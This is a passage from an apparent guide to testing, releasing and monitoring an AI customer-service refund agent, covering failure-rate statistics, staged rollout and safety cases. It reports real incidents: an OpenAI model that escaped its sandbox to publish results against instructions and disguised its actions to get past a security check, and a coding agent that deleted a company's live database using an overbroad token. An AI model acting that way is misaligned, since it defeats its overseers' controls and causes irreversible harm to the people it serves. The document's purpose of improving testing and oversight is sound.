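The best-known use of this arithmetic for autonomous systems is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a fleet's rate was no higher, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

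Measuring a failure rate takes much more testing than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate the rate to within 20 percent, testers need to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 failures. If the failures are deaths and they occur at the rate for human drivers, that takes 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same fleet. For a refund agent that fails once in 1,000 requests, it takes about 96,000 runs.

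Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release. Waymo's driverless taxis have since come close to the first figure. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports 271 million driverless miles and the company's estimate that its taxis had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. But Waymo drove those miles in service, so they could not have informed the original decision to release. Measuring the rate of more common events takes fewer miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which the taxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

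The shop has an easier problem, because it can run many copies of its sandbox at once. Jain and Sandhu paid 1.75 cents per conversation for their simulated customer. At that price, 30,000 conversations would cost about $525, plus the cost of running the agent. The rule of three also requires the runs to be independent and representative, which is harder to achieve.

### Repeated trials of one task

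If the agent passes all 3,000 runs of the kettle task, the shop can be confident that it fails that task less than 0.1 percent of the time. But the shop has learned almost nothing about how the agent handles a refund for a toaster bought with a gift card. The agent might get every gift-card refund wrong, and the shop wouldn't find out by running more kettle trials.

The same problem arises, less obviously, when testers run 30 tasks 100 times each and report 3,000 runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against pooling repeated answers as though they were independent. The uncertainty in an average score has two sources:

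variance = σ_b²/m + σ_w²/(mT)

Here m is the number of tasks and T is the number of trials per task. σ_b² measures how much the true pass rate differs between tasks, and σ_w² measures how much results vary between trials of the same task. Adding tasks reduces both terms, but adding trials reduces only the σ_w² term.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, compare two ways to divide 400 runs. With 100 tasks and four trials each, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the average, is 68 percent lower than with ten tasks and 40 trials each. They assume that the variance between tasks (σ_b²) is five times the variance between trials of the same task (σ_w²). This ratio is larger than they measured in their own experiments, but the reduction is still 65 percent when the two variances are equal.

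They also measured the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

On GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty of the tasks. This number lets testers work out roughly how many independent runs their results are worth:

effective runs = mT / (1 + (T − 1) × ICC)

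With an ICC of 0.5, 30 tasks run 100 times each are worth about 59 independent runs.

If the agent never fails, its results don't vary, so the testers can't calculate an ICC. A cautious alternative is to count tasks. If the shop picked its 30 tasks at random from real requests and the agent never failed any of them, up to 3/30, or 10 percent, of requests could still be of a kind it regularly gets wrong.

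Different tasks can be related too. Miller examined a reading test with several questions about each passage, and found that the correct standard error was about three times the one that treated every question as separate. Twenty paraphrases of the kettle complaint form a similar family. If the families are the same size, the testers can average the results within each and treat those averages as the observations:

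SE = √[ Σ(x_g − x̄)² / (G(G − 1)) ]

where x_g is the failure rate in one family, x̄ is the average over all of them and G is the number of families.

None of this matters if the shop cares only about the tasks in its suite. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has a wider margin of error, because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. The shop can use accuracy on the fixed set to check that last week's fixes still work, but it needs accuracy on the population to forecast bad refunds.

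To estimate its overall failure rate, the shop should run as many different requests as it can, once each. Repeated trials are for measuring consistency, as pass^k does, or for finding a rare fault on one important task. But even 3,000 different requests all run in the same sandbox. If its payment tool never times out, neither those runs nor any further ones will reveal failures caused by timeouts.

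### Reweighting a suite full of edge cases

A suite that testers have filled with edge cases makes the agent look worse than it will in use. Suppose the agent fails on 0.1 percent of ordinary requests and on 20 percent of partial returns, in which a customer sends back only some of the items in an order. Partial returns make up 2 percent of traffic. The testers multiply each failure rate by its share of real requests and add the results:

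(0.98 × 0.1%) + (0.02 × 20%) ≈ 0.5%

That is about 50 failures a day, 40 of them on partial returns. A suite split evenly between the two kinds of request would show a failure rate of about 10 percent, which is 20 times the actual rate.

The correction also shows where more testing would help. Suppose the testers ran 1,000 requests of each kind and saw one failure on the ordinary requests and 200 on the partial returns. The failure rate for partial returns is uncertain by about 2.5 percentage points either way, which changes the forecast by only five failures a day. But one failure in 1,000 ordinary requests is compatible with a rate as high as 0.47 percent, which would add about 37 failures a day. The shop should therefore use most of its additional runs on ordinary requests if it wants to improve the forecast, and on partial returns, where it expects most of the failures, if it wants to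 improve the agent.

The weights have to come from actual traffic, and they change. If partial returns rise to 5 percent of requests after Christmas, the failure rate more than doubles to 1.1 percent with no change to the agent. Some cases can't have a weight. If an automated auditor gets the agent to grant a late refund on its sixth excuse, the shop should fix the fault but leave the case out of the forecast.

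### Comparing two versions

Suppose the current agent fails 55 of 250 difficult test requests (22 percent) and a new version fails 40 of another 250 (16 percent). For two separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

which here is 3.5 points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the six-point difference, from about −1 to 13 points. The new version may be much better or very slightly worse.

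If the true improvement is six points, a test of this size will produce an interval that excludes zero only about 40 percent of the time. Raising that to 80 percent takes about 670 runs of each version. Detecting a large improvement takes far fewer runs, which is why Anthropic considers 20 to 50 tasks enough early in development. A change that cuts failures from 60 to 20 percent shows up clearly in 50 runs of each version.

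The shop can get more from 250 runs by giving both versions the same requests. Some requests are hard for any agent, and pairing removes that source of noise. Suppose the results look like this:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Current version passes** | 190 | 5 |
| **Current version fails** | 20 | 35 |

The totals are still 55 and 40 failures, but the interval for the improvement is now about 2 to 10 points. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test for such data, which uses only the requests on which the versions disagree:

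χ² = (|20 − 5| − 1)² / (20 + 5) = 7.84

When two versions are equally good, this figure exceeds 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time, so the improvement is probably real. Pairing helps more when the versions fail on more of the same requests. With only 15 shared failures instead of 35, the same totals would have given a figure of 3.0, and the shop would still be unsure.

A team that tests many versions of an agent will find some that look better only by chance. Among 20 new versions that are no better or worse than the current one, about one will appear to differ at the 95 percent confidence level. The team should therefore test the apparent winner again on requests that played no part in choosing it.

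### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Some failures matter even when they are too rare to find by direct testing. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that occurs once in a hundred million. A test on a million prompts would probably miss it, but a model that answers ten billion would receive it about a hundred times. Researchers have tried to estimate such risks by extrapolation and by making failures artificially common.

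Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from near-failures. Instead of recording whether each request led to a failure, they measure the probability p that it would, for example by running it many times. They convert p to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such a score is. The points often lie close to a straight line, which the researchers extend to rarer requests.

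Two points are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the refund agent falsely reports a refund 1 percent of the time on the riskiest request in 100, and 5 percent of the time on the riskiest in 1,000. The scores are −1.53 and −1.10, so the score rises by 0.43 with each tenfold increase in requests. The riskiest request in 10,000, about one a day for the shop, should score −0.67, which means a failure probability of 14 percent.

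Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. That is accurate enough to tell a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to confirm that the shop will have fewer than one bad refund a day.

The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data, and that the test requests include the kinds that cause the worst failures in use. Schwarzer and Niekum showed that forecasts can be too low when these assumptions fail. Using real WildChat prompts labeled "toxic", they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and underestimated it for all eleven models. On one set of prompts, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. They propose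 training models to make their worst failures easier to forecast, but a company that rents its model from a supplier can't do this.

Instead of sampling directly, testers can use **importance sampling**. They sample from conditions in which failures are common, then give each failure a smaller weight to reflect how rarely it would occur in normal use. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled replies from a less safe model and reweighted them for the model under test. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, when direct sampling would probably have produced no failures.

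*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) combines reweighting with extrapolation. The method reverses the changes that safety training made to a model's word probabilities, then continues in the same direction, past the model as it was before that training, until failures are common. It then uses the failure rate there to estimate the finished model's rate. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method estimated rates down to about one in 100,000 with some 1,000 labelled runs, where direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands. But it requires the model's complete word probabilities from before and after the training, which a supplier has but its customers usually don't. The tests also used a small model on coding problems, so they give little indication of how well the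 method would work for long conversations with tools.

Importance sampling can give very inaccurate estimates when the altered model fails in different ways from the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. If the original model's typical failures hardly ever appear in the sample, the estimate may miss them or depend on a few runs with enormous weights. Reichherzer and colleagues found that reweighting produced large errors on longer pieces of code, which could fail in several ways. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

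The shop can use a simpler version of this idea without access to the model, because it controls the sandbox. In the earlier example, one request in 2,000 led to a payment whose confirmation got lost. The testers can make the confirmation get lost in every run. If 3,000 varied runs under this condition produce no double refund, the failure rate under that condition is below 0.1 percent. With five lost confirmations a day, the shop can expect less than one double refund from this cause every 200 days. With ordinary requests, the testers would have needed about six million clean runs to support the same bound. The result covers only this cause and depends on the shop's logs accurately recording how often confirmations get lost.

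### A release rule fixed in advance

Before it sees any results, the shop should decide what result would justify release. Williams and colleagues did something similar for their forecasts by registering the hypothesis that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in ChatGPT conversations at a rate of about 0.003 percent or more.

People tend to run a test again when they dislike the result. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has only a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 runs without a failure. But if the team repeats the 3,000-run test on the unchanged agent, it has a better than even chance of getting a batch with no failures within 14 attempts. Reporting only that batch would be misleading.

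A rule that allows no failures is also hard on good agents. Each of these rules shows with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent:

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance that an agent failing once in 10,000 requests will pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 97% |

If the shop can easily do more runs, it should choose the last rule, which is just as unlikely to pass a bad agent and rarely rejects a good one. The shop also has to choose a confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that 95 and 99 percent are common, but that carmakers sometimes accept 50 percent for components. At 99 percent confidence, showing that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 4,600 clean runs.

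How much failure the shop can tolerate depends on the harm. Ten wrong refunds a day cost it at most $1,000, and its accounts will show them. A false report of a refund is worse, because the customer bears the loss and the shop may never find out. The rule might look like this:

| Failure | Tolerable level | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing message | 200 a day (2%) | At most 4 failures in 500 runs |
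| Wrong refund of $100 or less | 10 a day (0.1%) | At most 2 failures in 6,300 runs |
| False report of a refund | 1 a day (0.01%) | No failures in 30,000 runs |
| Refund above $100, or another customer's data revealed | None | The payment tool and database block the action, and no targeted test gets past them |

No number of runs can prove that a failure never happens, so the last row relies on limits outside the agent. For example, a payment tool can reject any refund above $100 regardless of what the model does, and testers can check that limit directly.

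The written rule should also name the agent's version, the source of the requests, the weights and the graders. If the agent fails, the team has to change it before testing again. The count of runs then restarts from zero with new requests, because the earlier runs tested a different agent and the team has already seen the old requests.

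## Release, monitoring and retesting

Once the refund agent meets its release rule, the shop can move it out of the sandbox in stages. The agent gets more freedom at each stage, so the shop learns more about it, but its mistakes can reach more people.

| Stage | What it can reveal | Whom a mistake could harm | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent works beside staff without acting | Gaps in the records, and requests that nobody tested | Customers whose details leak | Any action that gets past the block |
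| The agent serves a few customers, and staff approve its actions | Which proposals staff correct, and why | A few customers, if staff approve a mistake | Staff reject more payments than the shop allowed for, or approve planted mistakes |
| A random share of customers gets the agent, and the rest get staff | Whether customers receive their money, complain or come back | Everyone in the agent's group | One refund above $100, or more false refund reports than the limit |
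| Every customer gets the agent | Rare failures, and changes over the year | Everyone | The same limits, applied separately to each kind of request |

### Working beside staff without acting

Engineers call the first stage **shadow mode**. The agent receives real requests, but the system blocks every external write and every irreversible action, as Qi and colleagues describe it. A clerk handles the request about the cracked kettle as usual, while the agent records the refund it would have paid and the message it would have sent.

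*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to agents for small and medium-sized companies, calls shadow mode the most important discipline in a first project. It can expose missing data, fragile connections between systems, needless handovers, and corrections that staff make without anyone noticing. These hidden corrections are hard to find in a sandbox. Suppose one courier often marks parcels as delivered a day early, and the clerks have learned to allow for it. The sandbox's copy of the order database has the same wrong dates, so the agent refuses a claim on day 31 that any clerk would pay.

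Shadow mode, like replay, can't show how a conversation would have gone if the agent had asked its own questions, because the customer is answering the clerk's. The stand-in for the payment tool also fails only if someone makes it fail, so this stage would probably not have revealed the false report in the kettle trial. When the agent and the clerk disagree, either may be wrong, so somebody has to read those cases. No customer can lose money at this stage, but the model's supplier receives real names and addresses, so the shop needs the same legal advice and contract as for replay.

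### Acting with approval

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company T-Tech introduced a customer support system. T-Tech first recorded its staff at work, typically for a week, and trained a model to predict their next action. The model then proposed actions, and staff accepted or corrected the ones that could affect a customer.

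Staff accepted 92 percent of the model's proposals to transfer a conversation and 87 percent of its proposed clicks, but only 51 percent of its messages to customers. These figures understate the model's performance, because T-Tech's annotators examined samples from 9,370 rejected proposals and attributed 37 percent of rejections to a clerk's preferences or to optional steps. The shop should therefore ask staff for a reason whenever they reject a refund.

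The model also learned things from the corrections that it had not learned from the old records. In a set of cases where staff had overruled a proposal, a model trained only on past work chose the right action 15 percent of the time. Adding a week of corrections to the training data raised this to 26 percent, with almost no loss of performance on ordinary cases. A shop that rents its model may be unable to retrain it, but can turn the corrections into tests.

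T-Tech next trained a second model to estimate whether staff would accept a proposal, and let the system act alone only when the estimate passed a threshold. It set the threshold so that staff would have accepted a target share of the actions the system took alone, such as 90 percent. A 90 percent target would be far too low for refunds, since staff might have refused one automatic payment in ten. At first, a clerk still checked the final step of every session.

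T-Tech then spent a week comparing the system with staff working alone, with about 15,500 customers in each group. Staff time per customer fell from 227 to 139 seconds, and blind ratings showed no statistically significant difference in how correctly the two groups' problems were resolved. The system completed 45 percent of sessions without staff. However, Borovkov and colleagues also count a session as automated if the customer stops replying, so the kettle customer who thanked the agent for a refund that did not exist would count as a success.

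Approval protects customers only while staff check each proposed refund carefully. After 200 correct proposals in a row, a clerk may start approving them without reading. The shop can test for this by slipping in a few wrong proposals that cannot lead to a payment.

### A small release and a live comparison

In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) report that Nubank starts each new version of an agent on 1 to 5 percent of traffic. The bank watches customer satisfaction, errors, and how many conversations go to staff.

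For the refund shop, 1 percent of requests is 100 a day. A month without a wrong refund would cover about 3,000 conversations, enough to show that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. Confirming the limit of one false refund report in 10,000 would take 300 days. A small release is therefore a slow way to measure rare failures, and is mainly useful for exposing problems nobody expected.

The stage also has to last long enough for people to notice harm. If the agent tells customers that their money will arrive within five days, nobody will complain about a missing refund on the second day. The shop can shorten the wait by running a nightly program that compares each refund the agent promised with the refunds table.

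In a live comparison, the shop assigns customers to the agent or to staff at random, so that differences between the customers do not distort the result. It has to count everyone it assigned, including those the agent passes to staff. Gupta and colleagues note that an agent's satisfaction score can rise simply because it passes on difficult or frustrated customers. If the shop surveyed only the customers the agent served to the end, a worse agent could score higher.

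The shop should decide beforehand what will end the comparison, as *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends for limited releases. It also needs another way to serve customers if the comparison stops, because a shop that has already let its refund clerks go cannot quickly return to the old process.

After full release, an average over all requests can hide a problem in one small group. T-Tech divides its sessions by topic and sets limits for each. If a topic exceeds its limits, the system goes back to asking for approval on that topic only. Topics with too few examples continue to require approval. For example, the refund agent could need approval for gift-card refunds but still refund card payments on its own.

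### Why a sandbox result expires

A test result describes how one version of an agent handled one set of requests at one time. The supplier may later replace the model, and the shop may edit the prompt, change a tool or extend the return period. Even if nobody changes the agent, customers' requests change over time. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) treats live traffic as a benchmark in its own right because no recording fully matches it.

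Williams and colleagues compared how much rates of misbehaviour changed while each ChatGPT model was in use with how much they changed from one model to the next. For the median category, rates changed more while a model was in use. Above the 75th percentile the pattern reversed, so the biggest changes came with new models.

OpenAI updated the models' standing instructions and made other adjustments while the models were in use, so the comparison cannot show how much of the variation came from those changes and how much from changes in what people asked. Small weekly counts may also have added noise, although the researchers excluded weeks with unusually little data. Whatever the cause, a rate that the shop measures in March may be wrong by June, even if the model is the same. The shop should measure the rate regularly, keep a dated log of every change, and test most thoroughly when the model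 changes.

A fixed set of tests also loses value as agents improve. Anthropic points out that a suite with a 100 percent pass rate can reveal a decline but can no longer show improvement. It gives the example of Qodo, a code review company that was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's short coding tests did not capture the model's gains on longer tasks.

Teams also tune their agents to the tests, often without meaning to. Each time the shop's engineers read a failed task and edit the prompt, the agent gets better at that task and perhaps at nothing else. To measure this effect, they can write 50 new tasks each month from recent conversations. If the agent passes 99 percent of the old tasks but only 88 percent of equally difficult new ones, the old score overstates how well it handles new tasks.

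### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026, OpenAI described a model with failures that the company's tests had missed. The model could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited number of employees access to the model and monitored its actions.

In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark in which participants compete to train a small language model with the fewest steps. It was told to post its results only on OpenAI's Slack, but the benchmark's own instructions call for a public submission, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one found a weakness in the sandbox after about an hour and published the result. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen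 the method, and six later record entries cite it.

In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the problem it was solving. When a security check stopped it, the model disguised what it was doing and wrote in its reasoning that its goal was to get past the check.

OpenAI's existing tests suited models that worked for shorter periods and had fewer chances to try again after a refusal. Its safeguards mostly checked one action at a time, but a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result nobody would approve. For example, the refund agent could pay a $120 claim as two $60 refunds.

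OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the new model to retain them. A new monitor reads the whole run and can pause it and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the safeguards on, and restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention.

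The replay is weaker evidence than the incidents themselves. OpenAI says the safeguards caught considerably more misconduct than before and missed only low-severity cases, but it gives no counts. One missed case was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, which did no damage only because it timed out. A stricter reviewer might rate it as more severe. The replayed model also did not always attempt the same misconduct, so an uneventful run does not prove that a safeguard worked.

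The account supports staged release, because limited access and close monitoring allowed OpenAI to notice the problem and stop. But the first incident also affected people who had no access to the model, so restricting who can use an agent does not necessarily limit who it affects.

### A deleted database

PocketOS, which sells software to car rental companies, had a more damaging failure on 24 April 2026. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the company was using the commercial coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in its staging environment. The agent encountered a mismatched credential. A report in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) says the agent tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume instead of asking for help. That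 volume held the company's live database.

*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports 30 hours of chaos for the business. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data.

The agent had found an access token on the user's machine. The Daily WTF's *empty pockets* quotes the founder's explanation that PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete live data. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens were available but that the process for creating a token did not make this choice obvious. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but the API that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

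A properly isolated sandbox would have prevented the damage. PocketOS's staging environment was supposed to be separate from its live system, but the agent could reach a working credential for the live system. A search for such credentials before the task began could have found it.

A test of the agent's behaviour might have missed the danger, because PocketOS believed that the token could manage only domains. Testers could have planted a token, created a mismatch and watched what the agent did. But if they had built a mock hosting service based on that belief, it would have rejected the deletion and left the database intact. The test would then have detected the danger only if the grader counted the attempted deletion as a failure.

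The most direct test does not need an agent. Someone creates a token in the usual way and uses it on an empty project to try every action the token should not allow. The shop can do the same with its payment credential by requesting a $101 refund in the payment provider's test mode.

### Which changes call for which retests

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) advises testing an agent after any change to its prompt, knowledge base, tools or model. The tests can differ with the change:

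| Change | Example | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier replaces the model with a newer one | The whole suite, then replay, then a new staged release |
| Prompt | The shop adds a sentence about gift cards | Gift-card tasks many times, and the rest of the suite |
| Tool | The payment service introduces a new error code | The mocked tool against the real one, then every task that uses it |
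| Policy | The return period goes from 30 to 60 days | The expected outcomes first, then claims just inside and outside the new limit |
| Authority | The agent may now refund up to $200 | The new limit, followed by staff approval of refunds between $100 and $200 |
| Customers | Many people return Christmas presents | Recent conversations in replay, with new weights for each kind of request |
| None that anyone knows of | The supplier may have changed something without notice | The regression suite every week |

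A policy change can make existing tests wrong. If the limit rises to 60 days, a task that still expects a refusal on day 45 would fail an agent that correctly pays.

Switching to a better model can break a working agent. When Nubank moved an agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the agent stopped looking up customers' details before it replied. Its instructions didn't explicitly require this step, but GPT-4.1 had inferred it from the context. Adding one instruction fixed the problem, and the GPT-5 version then did better on most checks, although its answers were longer. Nubank now runs its full set of tests before changing models.

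Gupta and colleagues say that fixing one step of a prompt does not require retesting the entire prompt. But according to *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a change to an agent does not directly show which test questions it affects. For example, a sentence about gift cards could make the agent more hesitant about every payment. The paper estimates the full score from a partial run and earlier results, but it does not measure how well this method detects new failures. A partial run is fine while an engineer is trying out wordings, but the shop should run every test before release, especially since simulated customers are so cheap.

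### Using a regression suite

A regression suite contains tasks that the agent already passes, so its pass rate should be close to 100 percent. Anthropic lets difficult tasks "graduate" into the suite once the agent passes them reliably. Tasks that first tested whether the agent could do something at all are then used to check that it still can.

Random variation makes the results harder to interpret than those of ordinary software tests. Suppose the shop has 200 tasks and the agent passes each one 99 percent of the time. The chance of at least one failure in a complete run is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent, even if nothing has changed. A rule that blocked a release after any failure would therefore block most releases.

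*CASPER* (2026) proposes looking for declines in groups of related tasks instead. If the agent normally passes 99 percent of trials, three or more failures among 20 gift-card tasks would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 runs. The same three failures spread over the whole suite would not be unusual. The shop should investigate even a single serious failure, such as a double refund, and rerun that task many times.

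### Turning live failures into tests

*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system in which traces from live conversations go into a review queue and a set of replay cases. The traces never change the agent's rules directly, and every update has to pass the replay before it goes live. The review matters because live conversations don't come with known correct answers. When a customer complains about a refusal, for example, someone has to decide whether the agent was wrong before the case can become a test.

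Anthropic suggests starting with the failures users report and prioritizing those that affect users most. But few users report problems, and those who do tend to report severe ones, so the shop should also read a random sample of conversations each week.

Reproducing the failure is often the hardest step, because the agent may act differently the second time and the records may have changed. *Chronicle* (2026) presents a tool that records each model call and tool call. Developers can run new code at chosen points and use the recorded replies everywhere else. Suppose the shop adds a program that blocks any message promising a refund unless the refunds table contains one. The tool could replay the recorded false promise about the kettle and check that the program blocks it.

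For six recorded failures, complete replays reproduced each run identically 20 times. Tests that ran some new code caught every original failure, accepted the correct fixes, and detected deliberately broken versions of a fix that a test using only recorded replies had missed. Six cases is a small sample, and the method is best suited to fixes in the code around the model. If the shop fixes the false promise by editing the prompt, the model's old replies don't show how it will respond to the new one, so the testers have to rerun the agent itself.

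OpenAI found that when a model improved on tests built from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in use. That is good evidence for keeping such tests, but a suite made only of past incidents would be poor at detecting new kinds of failure.

### Releasing early or testing longer

OpenAI concludes from its long-running model that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour, and that developers should pair testing with early, limited release. The objection is that developers then learn from failures that affect real people. A customer seeking a $38 refund, for example, has not agreed to help improve the shop's agent. As Alcobaça and colleagues note, a live comparison exposes customers to the change under test, and monitoring usually finds a problem only after it has reached someone.

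Whether a small release or further sandbox testing reveals more depends on the failure. One request in 2,000 leads to a payment with a lost confirmation, so this case would occur about once every 20 days in a release to 1 percent of customers, while the sandbox can produce it thousands of times in a night. For failures that testers can already describe, further sandbox testing is faster and safer. But testers cannot reproduce a courier's habit or a token's extra permissions in the sandbox if nobody knows about them, and running more trials there will not help.

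The harm also has to be small and reversible. With 100 requests a day and a firm limit of $100 on each, the agent could wrongly pay out at most $10,000 a day, and the shop would bear the loss. The nightly check can correct a false refund report by the next morning. But nobody can take back a home address that the agent has shown to a stranger, just as OpenAI could not take back the method its model had published. The shop should not rely on a live trial to discover that kind of failure.

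The case for early release is therefore strongest when staff still approve every payment and message. T-Tech's model learned from a week of corrections at that stage, and customers saw few of the mistakes that staff had corrected. The shop could release its agent with staff approval as soon as sandbox testing no longer reveals new kinds of failure, and let it act alone only after it has met the stricter limits. The shop should also tell customers that they are dealing with an AI agent and let them ask for a person instead.

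## Using the results for governance and client trust

Someone has to approve the refund agent's release, and people who never saw the tests may later ask why it was approved. They may include a regulator following up a complaint or another retailer deciding whether to buy the agent for its own customers. The shop can answer both with a **test record**, a short document that sets out what it tested, what happened, what it left untested and who accepted the remaining risk.

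### What goes into a test record

The shop can start from the list of details that companies report in Singapore's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), where outside specialists test their language-model applications. The sandbox belongs to the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA set up to promote AI testing. Participants describe the application, its underlying model, the risks they considered and the tests they chose. They also explain their methods, tools and metrics, the thresholds that separated good results from bad, and the difficulties they met.

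That list is for publication, so it leaves out the test results, which stay between the company and its tester. The shop's own record needs the results, along with the limits on the agent's authority and the name of the person who approved the release. An entry with invented figures might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Agent version | Version 1.4, with the exact model release, prompt and tool versions |
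| Permitted actions | Search orders, read the policy, refund up to $100 in total per order, hand over to staff |
| Intended outcomes | One correct refund for a valid claim, a refusal with a reason for an invalid one, a staff ticket for anything above $100 |
| Data sources | Requests picked at random from the last three months with identifying details replaced, simulated customers, a copy of the order database, a mocked payment service |
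| Results | 1 wrong refund in 6,300 runs (limit 2), no false refund reports in 30,000 (limit 0), 3 confusing messages in 500 (limit 4) |
| Failures found | Version 1.3 paid a $120 claim as two refunds of $60. The payment tool now limits the total per order. Version 1.4 once refunded a toaster instead of a kettle, cause unknown |
| Untested conditions | Photos of damage, languages other than English, two conversations about one order at the same moment |
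| Residual risk | Up to 10 wrong refunds and 1 false refund report a day |
| Decision | The head of customer service approved release to 1 percent of customers on 9 March. The finance manager accepted the possible losses |
| Valid until | 9 June, or any change to the model, prompt, tools or refund policy |

The residual risk is based on the upper limits on failure rates that the runs support, so it is higher than the rates the testers saw. Writing "no false refund reports" in that row would make a promise about every customer, but the result covers only 30,000 runs.

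The row on untested conditions is the easiest to neglect, because the team has no results to put in it. The testers can fill it by comparing the sandbox with the live service part by part, and by listing the conversations that their privacy filters removed. The shop can also use the row to decide what to do next. Until someone tests photos of damage, for example, the agent should hand over to staff when a customer sends one.

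A reader can't check a summary without the material behind it, so the shop should keep the tasks, the grader's code and the trace of every run, including runs from abandoned batches. If a customer later complains about a type of failure that nobody had thought of, the testers can search the old traces to see whether it also happened during testing.

### From a record to a safety case

A **safety case** is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft. For an AI agent, the safety case explains why the results recorded in sandbox tests justify letting it deal with customers.

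The argument needs a main claim specific enough to be wrong. "The refund agent is safe" is too vague. The shop could claim instead that version 1.4, refunding up to $100 per order without staff approval until 9 June, will make no more than ten wrong refunds and one false refund report a day, and no payment above $100. It then breaks this into smaller claims:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
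|---|---|---|
| The agent seldom makes a wrong refund | 1 in 6,300 runs | Real requests differ from the sample |
| The agent seldom reports a refund that does not exist | None in 30,000 runs | The live payment service fails in ways that the mocked one does not |
| No order can receive more than $100 | In test mode, the payment tool rejected a $101 refund and a second refund of $60 | Somebody changes the tool's settings |
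| The shop will notice false reports and correct them | The nightly check found all 20 that testers planted | The check stops running and nobody notices |

The first two claims assume that the sandbox behaves like the live service, and this assumption must be tested separately. Replaying the current agent on its own conversations is one way to do so. In the earlier example, that agent falsely reported refunds four times as often in live use as in replay. If the same gap applies to version 1.4, the main claim fails, because the 30,000 clean runs then support a limit of about four false reports a day instead of one.

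The claim about the $100 limit is much more robust because it depends on the payment tool, not the model. It would still hold if the supplier replaced the model. By writing out the argument, the shop can see which parts of its evidence a change would invalidate.

A safety case can also be a paper exercise. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by Charles Haddon-Cave, investigated the loss of a British military aircraft and its crew of 14 in Afghanistan in 2006. The aircraft's safety case was full of errors and missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades. A shop whose agent has handled refunds for a year without complaints could easily make the same mistake. It can guard against this by asking someone outside the project to argue against deploying the agent, and by including the objections and answers in the safety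 case.

### Britain's evidence without AI rules

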